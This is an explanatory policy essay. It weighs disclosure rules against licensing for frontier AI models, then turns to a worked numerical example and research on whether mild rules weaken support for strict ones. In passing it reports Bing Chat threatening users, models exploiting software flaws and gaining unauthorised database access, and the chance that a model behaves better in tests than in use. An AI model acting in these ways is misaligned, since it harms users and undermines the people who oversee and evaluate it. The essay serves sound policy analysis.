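# Disclosure rules as a first step toward licensing frontier AI

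## What disclosure duties and licences are

Governments have two broad ways to regulate a product that may be dangerous and that officials do not yet understand well. A disclosure duty legally requires the producer to publish or report information, but the producer needs nobody's permission to sell. Licensing, which some writers call approval regulation, bars a product or firm from operating until an authority has approved it. Public companies in the United States have disclosure duties about their finances, while new drugs and new types of aircraft need approval.

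Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for the companies that build them. Some people who expect these models to eventually need a licence favour enacting disclosure duties now and using what they reveal to decide on licensing later, an approach called transparency-first sequencing. Critics fear that lawmakers will stop at disclosure.

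*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed three building blocks for governing frontier AI models: processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into development, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They thought governments could start on standards and visibility immediately. They reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to a chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warned that rules made too early could become hard to change. Several other rules fall between reporting and licensing, and a country can stop at any of them.

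### Seven rules and one release

A hypothetical company, Alder, has finished training a model and wants to release it to the public on 1 June. In Alder's own tests, people with no laboratory training got further in planning a dangerous biology experiment with the model than with a search engine. Alder has added a filter that blocks such requests. Its managers think the filter is good enough, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

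The rules that might apply to Alder differ in who must act, who must prove something, and what happens on 1 June if the authority does nothing.

| Rule | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Nobody | Nobody | The release goes ahead |
| Mandatory disclosure | The developer, by publishing | The authority, if it alleges a false or missing statement | The release goes ahead and no official checks the statement |
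| Registration | The developer, by filing with the government | The authority, if it alleges a false or missing filing | The release goes ahead once the filing is in |
| Outside audit | The developer, by opening its model and records to an auditor | The developer, before the auditor | The release goes ahead with an audit report on file |
| Notification with a power to object | The developer files and waits; the authority must object in time | The authority | The release goes ahead when the waiting period ends |
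| Power to recall | The authority, after release | The authority | The model stays on the market |
| Licensing | The developer applies; the authority must decide | The developer | The model stays off the market |

Under voluntary publication, Alder can post all its test results, only the flattering ones, or none. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that voluntary schemes build baselines and organisations that later rules can draw on, but that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for frontier models.

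Under a mandatory disclosure law, Alder must publish the biology result and describe the filter. It may still release on 1 June, however alarming the result, because the law prohibits only hiding or misstating the danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, argues that officials need little expertise to require disclosure, because they can demand everything "material" and leave the company to gather it. Checking what the company submits takes more skill.

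Registration makes it illegal for a developer to release a model without first filing information with the government, which may or may not make it public. It is still a disclosure duty, since the developer needs no official's consent. Registration also depends on officials to enforce it. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and late sponsors can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of a sample of trials in violation, while the responsible agencies avoided punishing anyone.

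An auditor would attack Alder's filter, which nobody has yet done. Even if the auditor gets past it in an afternoon, an audit rule alone does not stop the release. It only creates a written record of the failure that a customer or a court may find. Much depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Guha and colleagues want pooled payment, limits on selling other services to the audited firm, and an oversight board like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

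Alder first faces a real chance of delay when the law requires it to notify an agency that has the power to object. US merger control works this way. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the parties to a large merger file papers and generally wait 30 days. If the agency wants more information, it issues a second request, and the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited again, typically for another 30 days. The agency must then obtain a court order or let the deal through. Under a law copied from this one, Alder would file on 1 May. If an official read the biology result and asked for the filter tests, Alder could not release on 1 June. If nobody read it, Alder could lawfully release on schedule.

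Under a recall system, the regulator acts after a product is released. American car makers certify their own vehicles without advance approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 description of its compliance office, the agency buys new cars from dealers, has contract laboratories test them, and investigates apparent failures. If the maker announces no recall, the agency must hold a public hearing before it can reach a final decision of noncompliance. An AI authority with the same powers would test Alder's model after 1 June, when the public was already using it. Whether a recall would then work depends on how Alder released the model. Alder can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has let people download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can get the copies back.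 Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but *Frontier AI Regulation* recounts that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

Under licensing, Alder must persuade the authority that the filter works, and the 1 June date has no effect until Alder does so. Drug approval is the usual precedent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for licensing frontier AI, describes the sequence at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): preclinical studies of dose and toxicity, several phases of clinical trials, an application containing all the results, and a review by a team of experts, who take 6 to 10 months to decide.

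Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes three points at which a government could require a licence: the computing cluster, the training run and the deployment. A government might license training, before deployment, because thieves can steal a model before its launch and a company can use one internally without launching it. Other proposals would license the firm instead of the model, much as states license doctors.

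The ranking from weak to strong is rough. Unlike a 30-day window, a recall power never expires, but officials can use it only once the public is exposed. The names of laws also mislead, since US pesticide "registration" is an approval in which officials weigh the costs and benefits of each pesticide's use. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty with enough paperwork can shut out small developers as a licence would, and that an audit rule can function as a licence when officials must review the audit before release.

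The last column of the table is a better guide to each rule than its name. It also shows how much the rule depends on state capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, data and legal power that let a government judge what companies tell it and act on that judgment. When an agency has too few people, notification provides little control because the review period ends before the agency can act, while licensing stalls the industry because applications aren't processed.

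### What a licensing authority must know

The authority can't rule on Alder's application until it knows which models the law covers, which tests count, what result is a failure, and who can judge the results.

Rules usually determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, as a threshold that perhaps no model had reached by 2023. When *Certified Safe* came out in August 2024, no model had crossed the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms give smaller models the same abilities, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models over time. Firms also design products to fall below limits, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips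 after the United States restricted exports of powerful ones to China. A threshold based on capability would track danger more closely, but the authority would have to test a model before it knew whether it had the legal power to require tests.

A crash test works because engineers know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no single use, and nobody can list in advance the situations that a test should copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* described the dangerous-capability tests of 2023 as largely bespoke. Examiners picked a behaviour and tried various methods to draw it out of the model. The paper called for standardised tests that relied little on the examiner's judgment and strongly indicated whether a model had the capability. In January 2024, Smith found the science of evaluation "very much in its infancy". Tests have improved since, but licensing requires better tests than disclosure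 does, because a company can publish a doubtful result with caveats, while a licensing authority has to use it to grant or refuse a licence.

Car regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. NHTSA (2020) considered vehicles too novel to be tested with its procedures, and held that manufacturers need not design their cars to suit those procedures. Manufacturers can still certify and sell such cars under self-certification, but under licensing someone would first have to devise a test or decide to do without one.

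Then somebody has to say what counts as failing. *Frontier AI Regulation* sketched four grades:

- A model with no severe risk needs no extra restriction.
- A model with no known severe risk but real uncertainty gets careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
- A model with severe risks and some safe uses goes out only with guardrails, such as identity checks on customers.
- A model whose severe risks nobody can confidently mitigate stays in the building.

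Sorting models into the grades is difficult because it depends on the baseline used for comparison. Under the paper's definition, a capability is dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could do without the model. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Given the same test result, an official could fail the chatbots for providing this help or pass them because an encyclopedia provides it too. Alder's volunteers did beat the search engine, but no experiment can determine how large a margin is too large.

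Finally, a licensing body needs people with technical expertise. Guha and colleagues quote a figure that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. Smith writes that a licensing body needs in-house technical staff, money, computing power for its own experiments and, perhaps above all, speed. Officials without expertise depend on the companies to explain the product, and *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that this invites regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. The FDA has some relevant experience, since it had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, but each of those devices has a narrow medical purpose to test against.

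Frontier models make all of this harder because their abilities can surprise the people who built them. Users discovered that a model solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step. A model can also gain abilities after the developer has tested it, when customers fine-tune it on new data or connect it to new tools. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it finds out some of what the model can do. If that is right, some of the evidence that a licensing authority would want before a release will exist only afterwards.

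Developers also update deployed models often, partly to fix faults, and the authority has to decide which updates are big enough to need a new licence. For medical devices, the FDA has begun to explore plans in which the maker describes future changes and one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach, or the timetables for drug review, would work for frontier models. The FDA's median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. In 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers suspect that some of the gain came from accepting weaker evidence. Frontier developers can replace a model within months, so even the faster review of a model might finish after its successor is out.

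*Certified Safe* tries to avoid the delay by starting early. Its scheme, adapted from aircraft certification, requires authorisation before training begins. While the model trains, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the developer receives a document stating the conditions of deployment. The paper advocates licensing but lacks firm answers on coverage, tests and failure. The five main obstacles it names include writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them, and the possibility that computation is a poor filter.

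### What to ask of each law

Drugs, securities and chemicals have all been subject to some kind of disclosure duty, so past experience can partly show whether a disclosure law can supply those answers. For each law, it matters what companies had to disclose, because officials learn much less from a list of ingredients than from test results. It also matters who, if anyone, used the information, whether officials, investors, journalists or competitors, and whether the authority gained staff, laboratories, test methods or legal powers that it would otherwise have lacked.

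Where a country did move from disclosure to approval, it matters whether the disclosures prompted the change or a disaster did while the disclosures went unread. A disclosure law that lasts for decades without leading to stronger control is a stable endpoint, whether or not anyone meant it as a first step. The time between the steps is also important, since a delay that one industry can tolerate may be far too long for another. Approval may not cover everything, either. Lawmakers can grandfather existing products, exempting them from the new requirement, and those may be the products that prompted the law.

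## The argument for disclosure first and the objections to it

The argument for transparency-first sequencing has four premises:

- Licensing rules written now would probably aim at the wrong risks, and lawmakers would find them hard to change.
- Disclosure duties cost developers little, and lawmakers can reverse them.
- Disclosure gives a government evidence about the risks, officials who can interpret it, and a basis for setting thresholds.
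- A licensing law written with that knowledge will work better than one written without it.

The case for disclosure first also depends on an unlisted assumption that lawmakers will return to licensing before the harm a licence would have prevented occurs. Several of the objections are to that assumption.

Many people who defend the premises are not asking for a licence. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advised California's governor to require more transparency but took no position on any bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed four disclosure measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) and ruled out having regulators approve the safety arguments that companies would publish. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical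 Optionality*, want governments to become able to regulate competently "when and if" the need becomes clear. Anthropic moved from backing disclosure to backing a form of approval, but a legislator could accept every premise about disclosure and go no further than requiring it.

### Why start with disclosure

The response to a 2010 advance in biology shows the risk of regulating too early. After a chief executive announced "the first life form out of a computer", Congress held a hearing, commentators feared that amateurs would build new pathogens at home, and some people wanted to restrict access to the knowledge. Guha and colleagues note that a later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute, found that most of these amateurs were still learning the basics. If home biology had required a license in 2010, inspectors would have spent most of their time on beginners. Guha and colleagues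 suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may work better against AI-assisted bioweapons than controls on models.

One false alarm doesn't show that most alarms are false, and some AI risks are now much better documented. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's disclosure law a year after it passed, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Lawmakers can no longer say they don't know about the risk, at least for hacking.

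Early rules can also be hard to undo. Chayes and colleagues draw this lesson from the history of the internet, where early design choices constrained what came later. The lesson is a reason not to rush into licensing, but it also applies to a disclosure law, which can acquire its own routines and defenders.

The claim that disclosure imposes little burden is easier to defend. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule sooner, because the rule helps to improve that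 understanding.

A government that sets its computation threshold in the wrong place does less harm if the threshold triggers registration rather than licensing. Under registration, some companies file unnecessary paperwork, whereas under licensing a harmless model may wait months for approval while a dangerous one just below the threshold goes on sale. Winter and Bullock also expect registration to place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost.

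The claim that disclosure rules are easy to reverse is less certain. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule without closing an agency, but a federal disclosure law might preempt, or displace, stricter state laws, and a mistake would then do more harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* rejects preemption by any federal law that doesn't meet certain minimum conditions.

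Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal illustrates the evidence that disclosure might produce. A developer would announce a major new capability, measured against its own safety plan, as soon as it observed it, without revealing how it achieved it. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and a safety case explaining why the model will pursue those goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who reported dangers. Alder, the hypothetical company with the worrying biology result, might have to report that result months before its 1 June release.

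The two men had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed on all four measures. A policy that both sides of such a dispute support is more likely to pass than a licensing requirement.

Chayes and colleagues wanted information on how companies acquire data, how they secure and test their models, and what happens after release. They also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents. Existing regulators could address some of the problems it revealed, and a review of their authority could show where they needed new powers. Officials should be able to change both the value of a threshold and the metric it uses. The report's executive summary proposes nothing closer to a second step after disclosure.

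The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Unless AI development slows, prescriptive rules will be no better at keeping up in 2030, so the argument supports permanent disclosure about as well as it supports disclosure as a first step.

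Winter and Bullock see reporting duties as a way for governments to learn to collect and analyse information about frontier models. They also want governments to have the capacity to test models before deployment, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and legal definitions that can change faster than statutes do. All this needs a budget. If a legislature enacts only the reporting duty and doesn't pay for officials, the government will receive filings but won't develop the expertise to analyse them.

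Disclosure cannot produce thresholds until there is agreement on how to measure, because thresholds need comparable results. If Alder measures its model against a search engine and a competitor measures its own against a textbook, officials cannot set one threshold for both. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, calling it "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Comparable transparency reports were among the requirements that depended on those prerequisites. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) argues for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.

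The last premise, that light rules can teach a government how to write stricter ones, has some precedent in European drug regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024) discuss in *An FDA for AI?*. European regulators long accepted weaker trials than the United States did, took summaries in place of full data, and approved drugs more easily. They later moved toward the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. However, Europe had an established American system to copy.

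### Objections and replies

Companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep the worst of it to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on their causes. A company may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be helping the other side in a future lawsuit.

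Casper and colleagues would make the records compulsory. If every developer must document its risk assessments and a court can compare a defendant's records with its peers', sparse records become a liability. But companies still have to interpret the duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

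A licence gives companies a much stronger motive to produce evidence. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a firm that needs approval runs more tests than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator wants, because its sales depend on the decision. The motive weakens once the firm has approval. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

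If drug companies neglect studies they have promised to the FDA, AI developers that never needed permission may not do better. A disclosure law may therefore never yield evidence as good as licensing would. Advocates of disclosure first can reply, correctly, that a licensing authority set up today would not know which tests to demand. But it would have the power to keep asking until it learned.

Another objection is that starting with disclosure could delay stronger rules. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The industries cast doubt on the science, then said that nobody knew enough to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues see similar reasoning in the AI debate, including in Newsom's call for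 empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. They also warn against reading too much into a clean record, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

They nevertheless support disclosure. Most of their fifteen recommended policies are documentation or reporting requirements, and they oppose waiting for proof before imposing even these. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of the fifteen and the United States with one, a government AI institute.

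Their warning applies equally after a disclosure law has passed, when an industry can ask for another year of reports before anyone considers a licence. Lawmakers could guard against this with a trigger, a fact or date named in the law that brings a stricter duty into force or obliges an authority to consider one. Casper and colleagues rely on persuasion instead. They tell companies worried about a slippery slope that stricter rules would come only if the new information convinced policymakers, which is less reassuring for people who expect licensing to be necessary than it is for the companies.

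Disclosure rules might also reduce political support for stronger regulation. Legislators who have passed an AI law can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to their published reports when someone proposes further rules. Researchers have run experiments on whether public support falls in this way. Advocates of disclosure expect it to also create some pressure for stronger rules, because each alarming report gives campaigners a new argument.

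California's experience so far fits the advocates' view better. In November 2026, a little over a year after the state's disclosure law passed, Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers over AI, baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The plan would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. But it is only a proposal, and the year's security incidents may have influenced Newsom more than any company's filing.

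Finally, AI may advance faster than governments can move from disclosure to licensing. Drug approval took most of a century to evolve, by Carpenter and Ezell's account, and medical device regulation took at least half a century. Winter and Bullock measure advances in AI in months. Carpenter and Ezell, who are generally sympathetic to learning by experiment, warn that the worst risks could leave a society in conditions "from which it is hard to escape". A government can't learn from a disaster of that kind and then legislate.

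Winter and Bullock counter that institutions take so long to build that waiting for certainty may leave no time to prepare, so governments should start now with the parts that nearly everyone accepts. This is a good argument against doing nothing but a much weaker one against licensing immediately, since a licensing authority would also need staff and would also learn from experience. In the United States, federal officials began to control some model releases in 2026 without waiting for a federal disclosure law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants safeguards on any such restriction, including mandatory disclosures and judicial review.

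### A worked example

How much these objections matter depends on how much better the later licence would be, how long it would take to introduce, and how likely lawmakers are to enact it. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government could enact a crude licence today that would bring a net benefit of 2 units a year. A better licence, designed with evidence from disclosure, would bring 6. Suppose also, for now, that disclosure itself brings no benefit. The comparison covers ten years.

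| Path | Calculation | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Crude licence from the start, never improved | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Three years of disclosure, then the better licence | 7 × 6 | 42 if enacted, 0 if not |
| Six years of disclosure, then the better licence | 4 × 6 | 24 if enacted, 0 if not |
| Crude licence with a 25% chance of becoming the better one after year three | 3 × 2 + 7 × (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2) | 27 on average |

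With three years of disclosure, the expected total is 42 multiplied by the chance that the later licence is enacted. This exceeds the crude licence's 20 only if that chance is above 20/42, or about 48%. A government that puts the chance at 50% should therefore slightly prefer to wait.

If disclosure lasts six years, the chance that the better licence follows has to exceed 20/24, or 83%, for disclosure first to be the better choice. That licence is as effective as before but is in force for fewer years, so each further year of waiting reduces its total benefit by 6 units. If disclosure lasts more than six years and eight months, the crude licence does more good even if the better one is certain to follow.

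Lawmakers can also improve a crude licence. If it has a 25% chance of becoming the better licence after year three, its expected total rises to 27. Three years of disclosure then have a higher expected total only if the chance of enactment exceeds 27/42, or 64%. Six years of disclosure cannot do better than the crude licence, because their total is 24.

The largest omission from this calculation is any benefit from disclosure itself. Published safety plans may lead companies to take more care, and incident reports may help them fix faults. Suppose disclosure is worth 1 unit a year while it is the only rule. Then three years of disclosure followed by the better licence bring 45 units in total, and ten years of disclosure alone bring 10. The break-even chance of getting the better licence falls from 48% to 29% against a crude licence that never improves, and from 64% to 49% against one that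 might. If disclosure is worth 2 units a year, it matches the unimproved crude licence even if the better licence never follows, so waiting loses nothing by comparison.

The example also assumes the crude licence can pass today. If it has only a 50% chance and failure leaves nothing in its place, its expected value drops from 20 to 10, and three years of disclosure need only a 24% chance of enactment. If the crude licence would do more harm than good, disclosure is the better choice at any chance of enactment above zero. Someone who believes early rules would target the wrong risks might well expect the licence to do net harm.

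Two further simplifications matter for AI in particular. The first is that the benefits arrive evenly, although the purpose of a licence might be to prevent a single catastrophe in year two. The second is that the chance of enactment is fixed, although the argument is largely about whether disclosure raises or lowers it.

### Whether licensing is the right goal

Some critics think frontier AI should never need a licence. If they are right, disclosure rules should not be judged by how likely they are to lead to licensing. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he draws on that experience to argue that licences protect those who hold them. Broadcasters accepted duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry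 later got many of them weakened or removed. Guha and colleagues also worry that regulation could favour powerful incumbents, and advise against creating a new AI super-agency. Their priorities include reporting harmful incidents.

Wheeler also objects that a licence for the biggest models would not cover anyone else. When he chaired the FCC, it shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. He expects freely available models to create the same problem, since anyone can download and modify them. The comparison works for fraud and fake video, which do not require a frontier model, but it is weaker for the dangers a frontier licence would address, which only the most capable models pose.

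Instead of licensing, he wants a new federal agency to enforce standards for the effects of all AI systems. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions whatever its design. But if the agency had to certify that a model met such standards before release, his proposal would be hard to distinguish from licensing.

Others favour different approaches. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that regulating domestic uses of AI is broadly feasible, but that there are structural limits on controlling development at the global frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in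 to certification by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball's earlier proposal with Kokotajlo could lead to this scheme as naturally as to a licence.

Carpenter and Ezell are cautious about drug-style approval for AI rather than hostile to it, because they find that AI lacks much of what makes drug approval workable. A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients, but customers can alter an AI model, so results from one version may not apply to the next. An unsuccessful drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, whereas an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals and uses it.

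Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. For frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities. Adversarial tests help, but testers look for problems they have imagined. Similarly, the stress tests officials ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

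AI developers also face no supervision comparable to that of banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022, and regulators see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. Training a frontier model may be detectable because it requires huge amounts of computing power, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Disclosure could reduce some of them. Registration would show officials who is training large models, documentation would let them follow a model through its modifications, and incident reports would add to the list of known harms. Disclosure would do much less about developers abroad or the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

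## Studies of whether a mild rule weakens support for a stricter one

Critics of starting with disclosure worry that a mild rule makes people less willing to support a strict one. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate and pollution policy, where the strict rule is a carbon tax or a limit on emissions. Others have studied whether mild policies instead make strict ones easier to adopt later.

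### Experiments on public support

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments for *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). Their mild policy was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding any option. It would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The strict policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon.

In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though adding the nudge did not stop anyone from choosing the tax.

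Later experiments varied the policies, the participants and the order of the questions. In some, the nudge was automatic enrolment in a workplace pension and the strict policy was an expansion of Social Security, the US state pension.

| Strict policy and set-up | Participants | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support alongside the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
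| Carbon tax, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed, later experiment | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, but with the pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying which policy came first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security expansion, varying which policy came first | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
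| Social Security expansion, policy school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Support for the tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for that nudge.

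The experiments that varied the order most closely resemble adopting disclosure rules before licensing, because some participants decided on the mild policy before they considered the strict one. Support for the strict policy was 18 percentage points lower in that group, for both the carbon tax and Social Security. The nudge also lowered support among policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

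Some of these results are weaker than they look in the table. In four of the nine comparisons with a related nudge, the gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The pooled effect across the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which researchers usually call small.

In the final experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Participants generally believed, wrongly, that the nudge would cut pollution at least as much as the tax. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, slightly above its level when people considered the tax first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. A legislature could apparently avoid much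 of the loss of support for a stricter policy by being frank about how little its mild policy does, though sponsors of a new law rarely do this.

People's own efforts can have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and asked half of them to tick off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The other half got no checklist, though some of them read a description of the campaign, according to Scientific American. People who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

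Werfel's follow-up surveys suggest why. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect, so a token step may not be enough to make people feel they have done their share. Werfel also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. A test of whether people had simply come to feel morally good about themselves was inconclusive.

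Other researchers have had mixed results. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found the effect again in New Zealand. The experiment, described in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. But Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the research and judged that such effects are often small and not inevitable. Raimi recommends presenting a modest action as a step toward a larger goal.

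*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only when the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry. The costs of licensing frontier AI would fall on a handful of companies, which suggests that disclosure rules would weaken support for licensing less than the carbon tax experiments imply. Hagmann and colleagues' evidence on costs is less clear. Stressing the cost of the tax to households didn't enlarge the drop in support, but making the tax sound cheaper eliminated the drop.

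### When companies act to head off a law

Companies that a strict law would regulate can also introduce the mild measure themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to test how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) reacted when companies set up a voluntary environmental programme. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

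A disclosure law resembles a voluntary programme that every company has joined, because it binds all the developers it covers. But obeying a law shows less goodwill than volunteering, so people may give companies less credit for it.

Companies can gain from volunteering even if nobody is fooled. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), with a model that has three steps:

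1. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. The people harmed by the pollution see the cuts and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to learn about the problem and find allies.
3. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government sets a legal limit that reflects the pressure from each.

The companies estimate what a law would require and how much it would benefit the residents. They then cut just enough pollution that the law's remaining benefit no longer justifies a campaign for it.

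As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a law would make factories cut their emissions of a pollutant by 10 tons, and residents value each ton cut at $1 million. Organising would cost the residents $4 million and lobbying another $2 million. If the factories do nothing, residents campaign, because they can spend $6 million to gain $10 million. If the factories voluntarily cut 4 tons, the law would add only 6 tons, worth $6 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the residents would gain nothing by campaigning.

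If each ton costs the factories $500,000 to cut, they spend $2 million instead of $5 million plus their own lobbying costs. The residents get $4 million of cleaner air without paying for a campaign, the same amount they would have had left after paying for a successful one. Nobody is worse off than under the law, but the factories emit 6 more tons. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett likewise found conditions under which both sides gain from voluntary action once the costs of political campaigns are counted.

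The comforting result holds only if the residents bear all the harm and judge it correctly. If the pollution also hurts people downstream who have no say, the same bargain can leave society worse off. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could likewise hurt many people who took no part in the campaign for or against a law.

In this model, how much the factories cut depends heavily on the cost of organising. If it rises to $8 million, a campaign costs as much as the whole benefit of the law and the factories need not cut anything, but if it falls to $1 million, they have to cut 7 tons to prevent a campaign. Published information about a danger probably lowers this cost, because campaigners don't have to find it themselves. Mandatory disclosure could then push companies into doing more, or make a strict law more likely if they don't. This is a reason to expect disclosure to have different effects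 from a voluntary pledge.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals that US factories had to report publicly under the Toxics Release Inventory. They used each state's conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, assuming that residents who already belong to such groups can organise more easily. Releases fell faster in states with more members.

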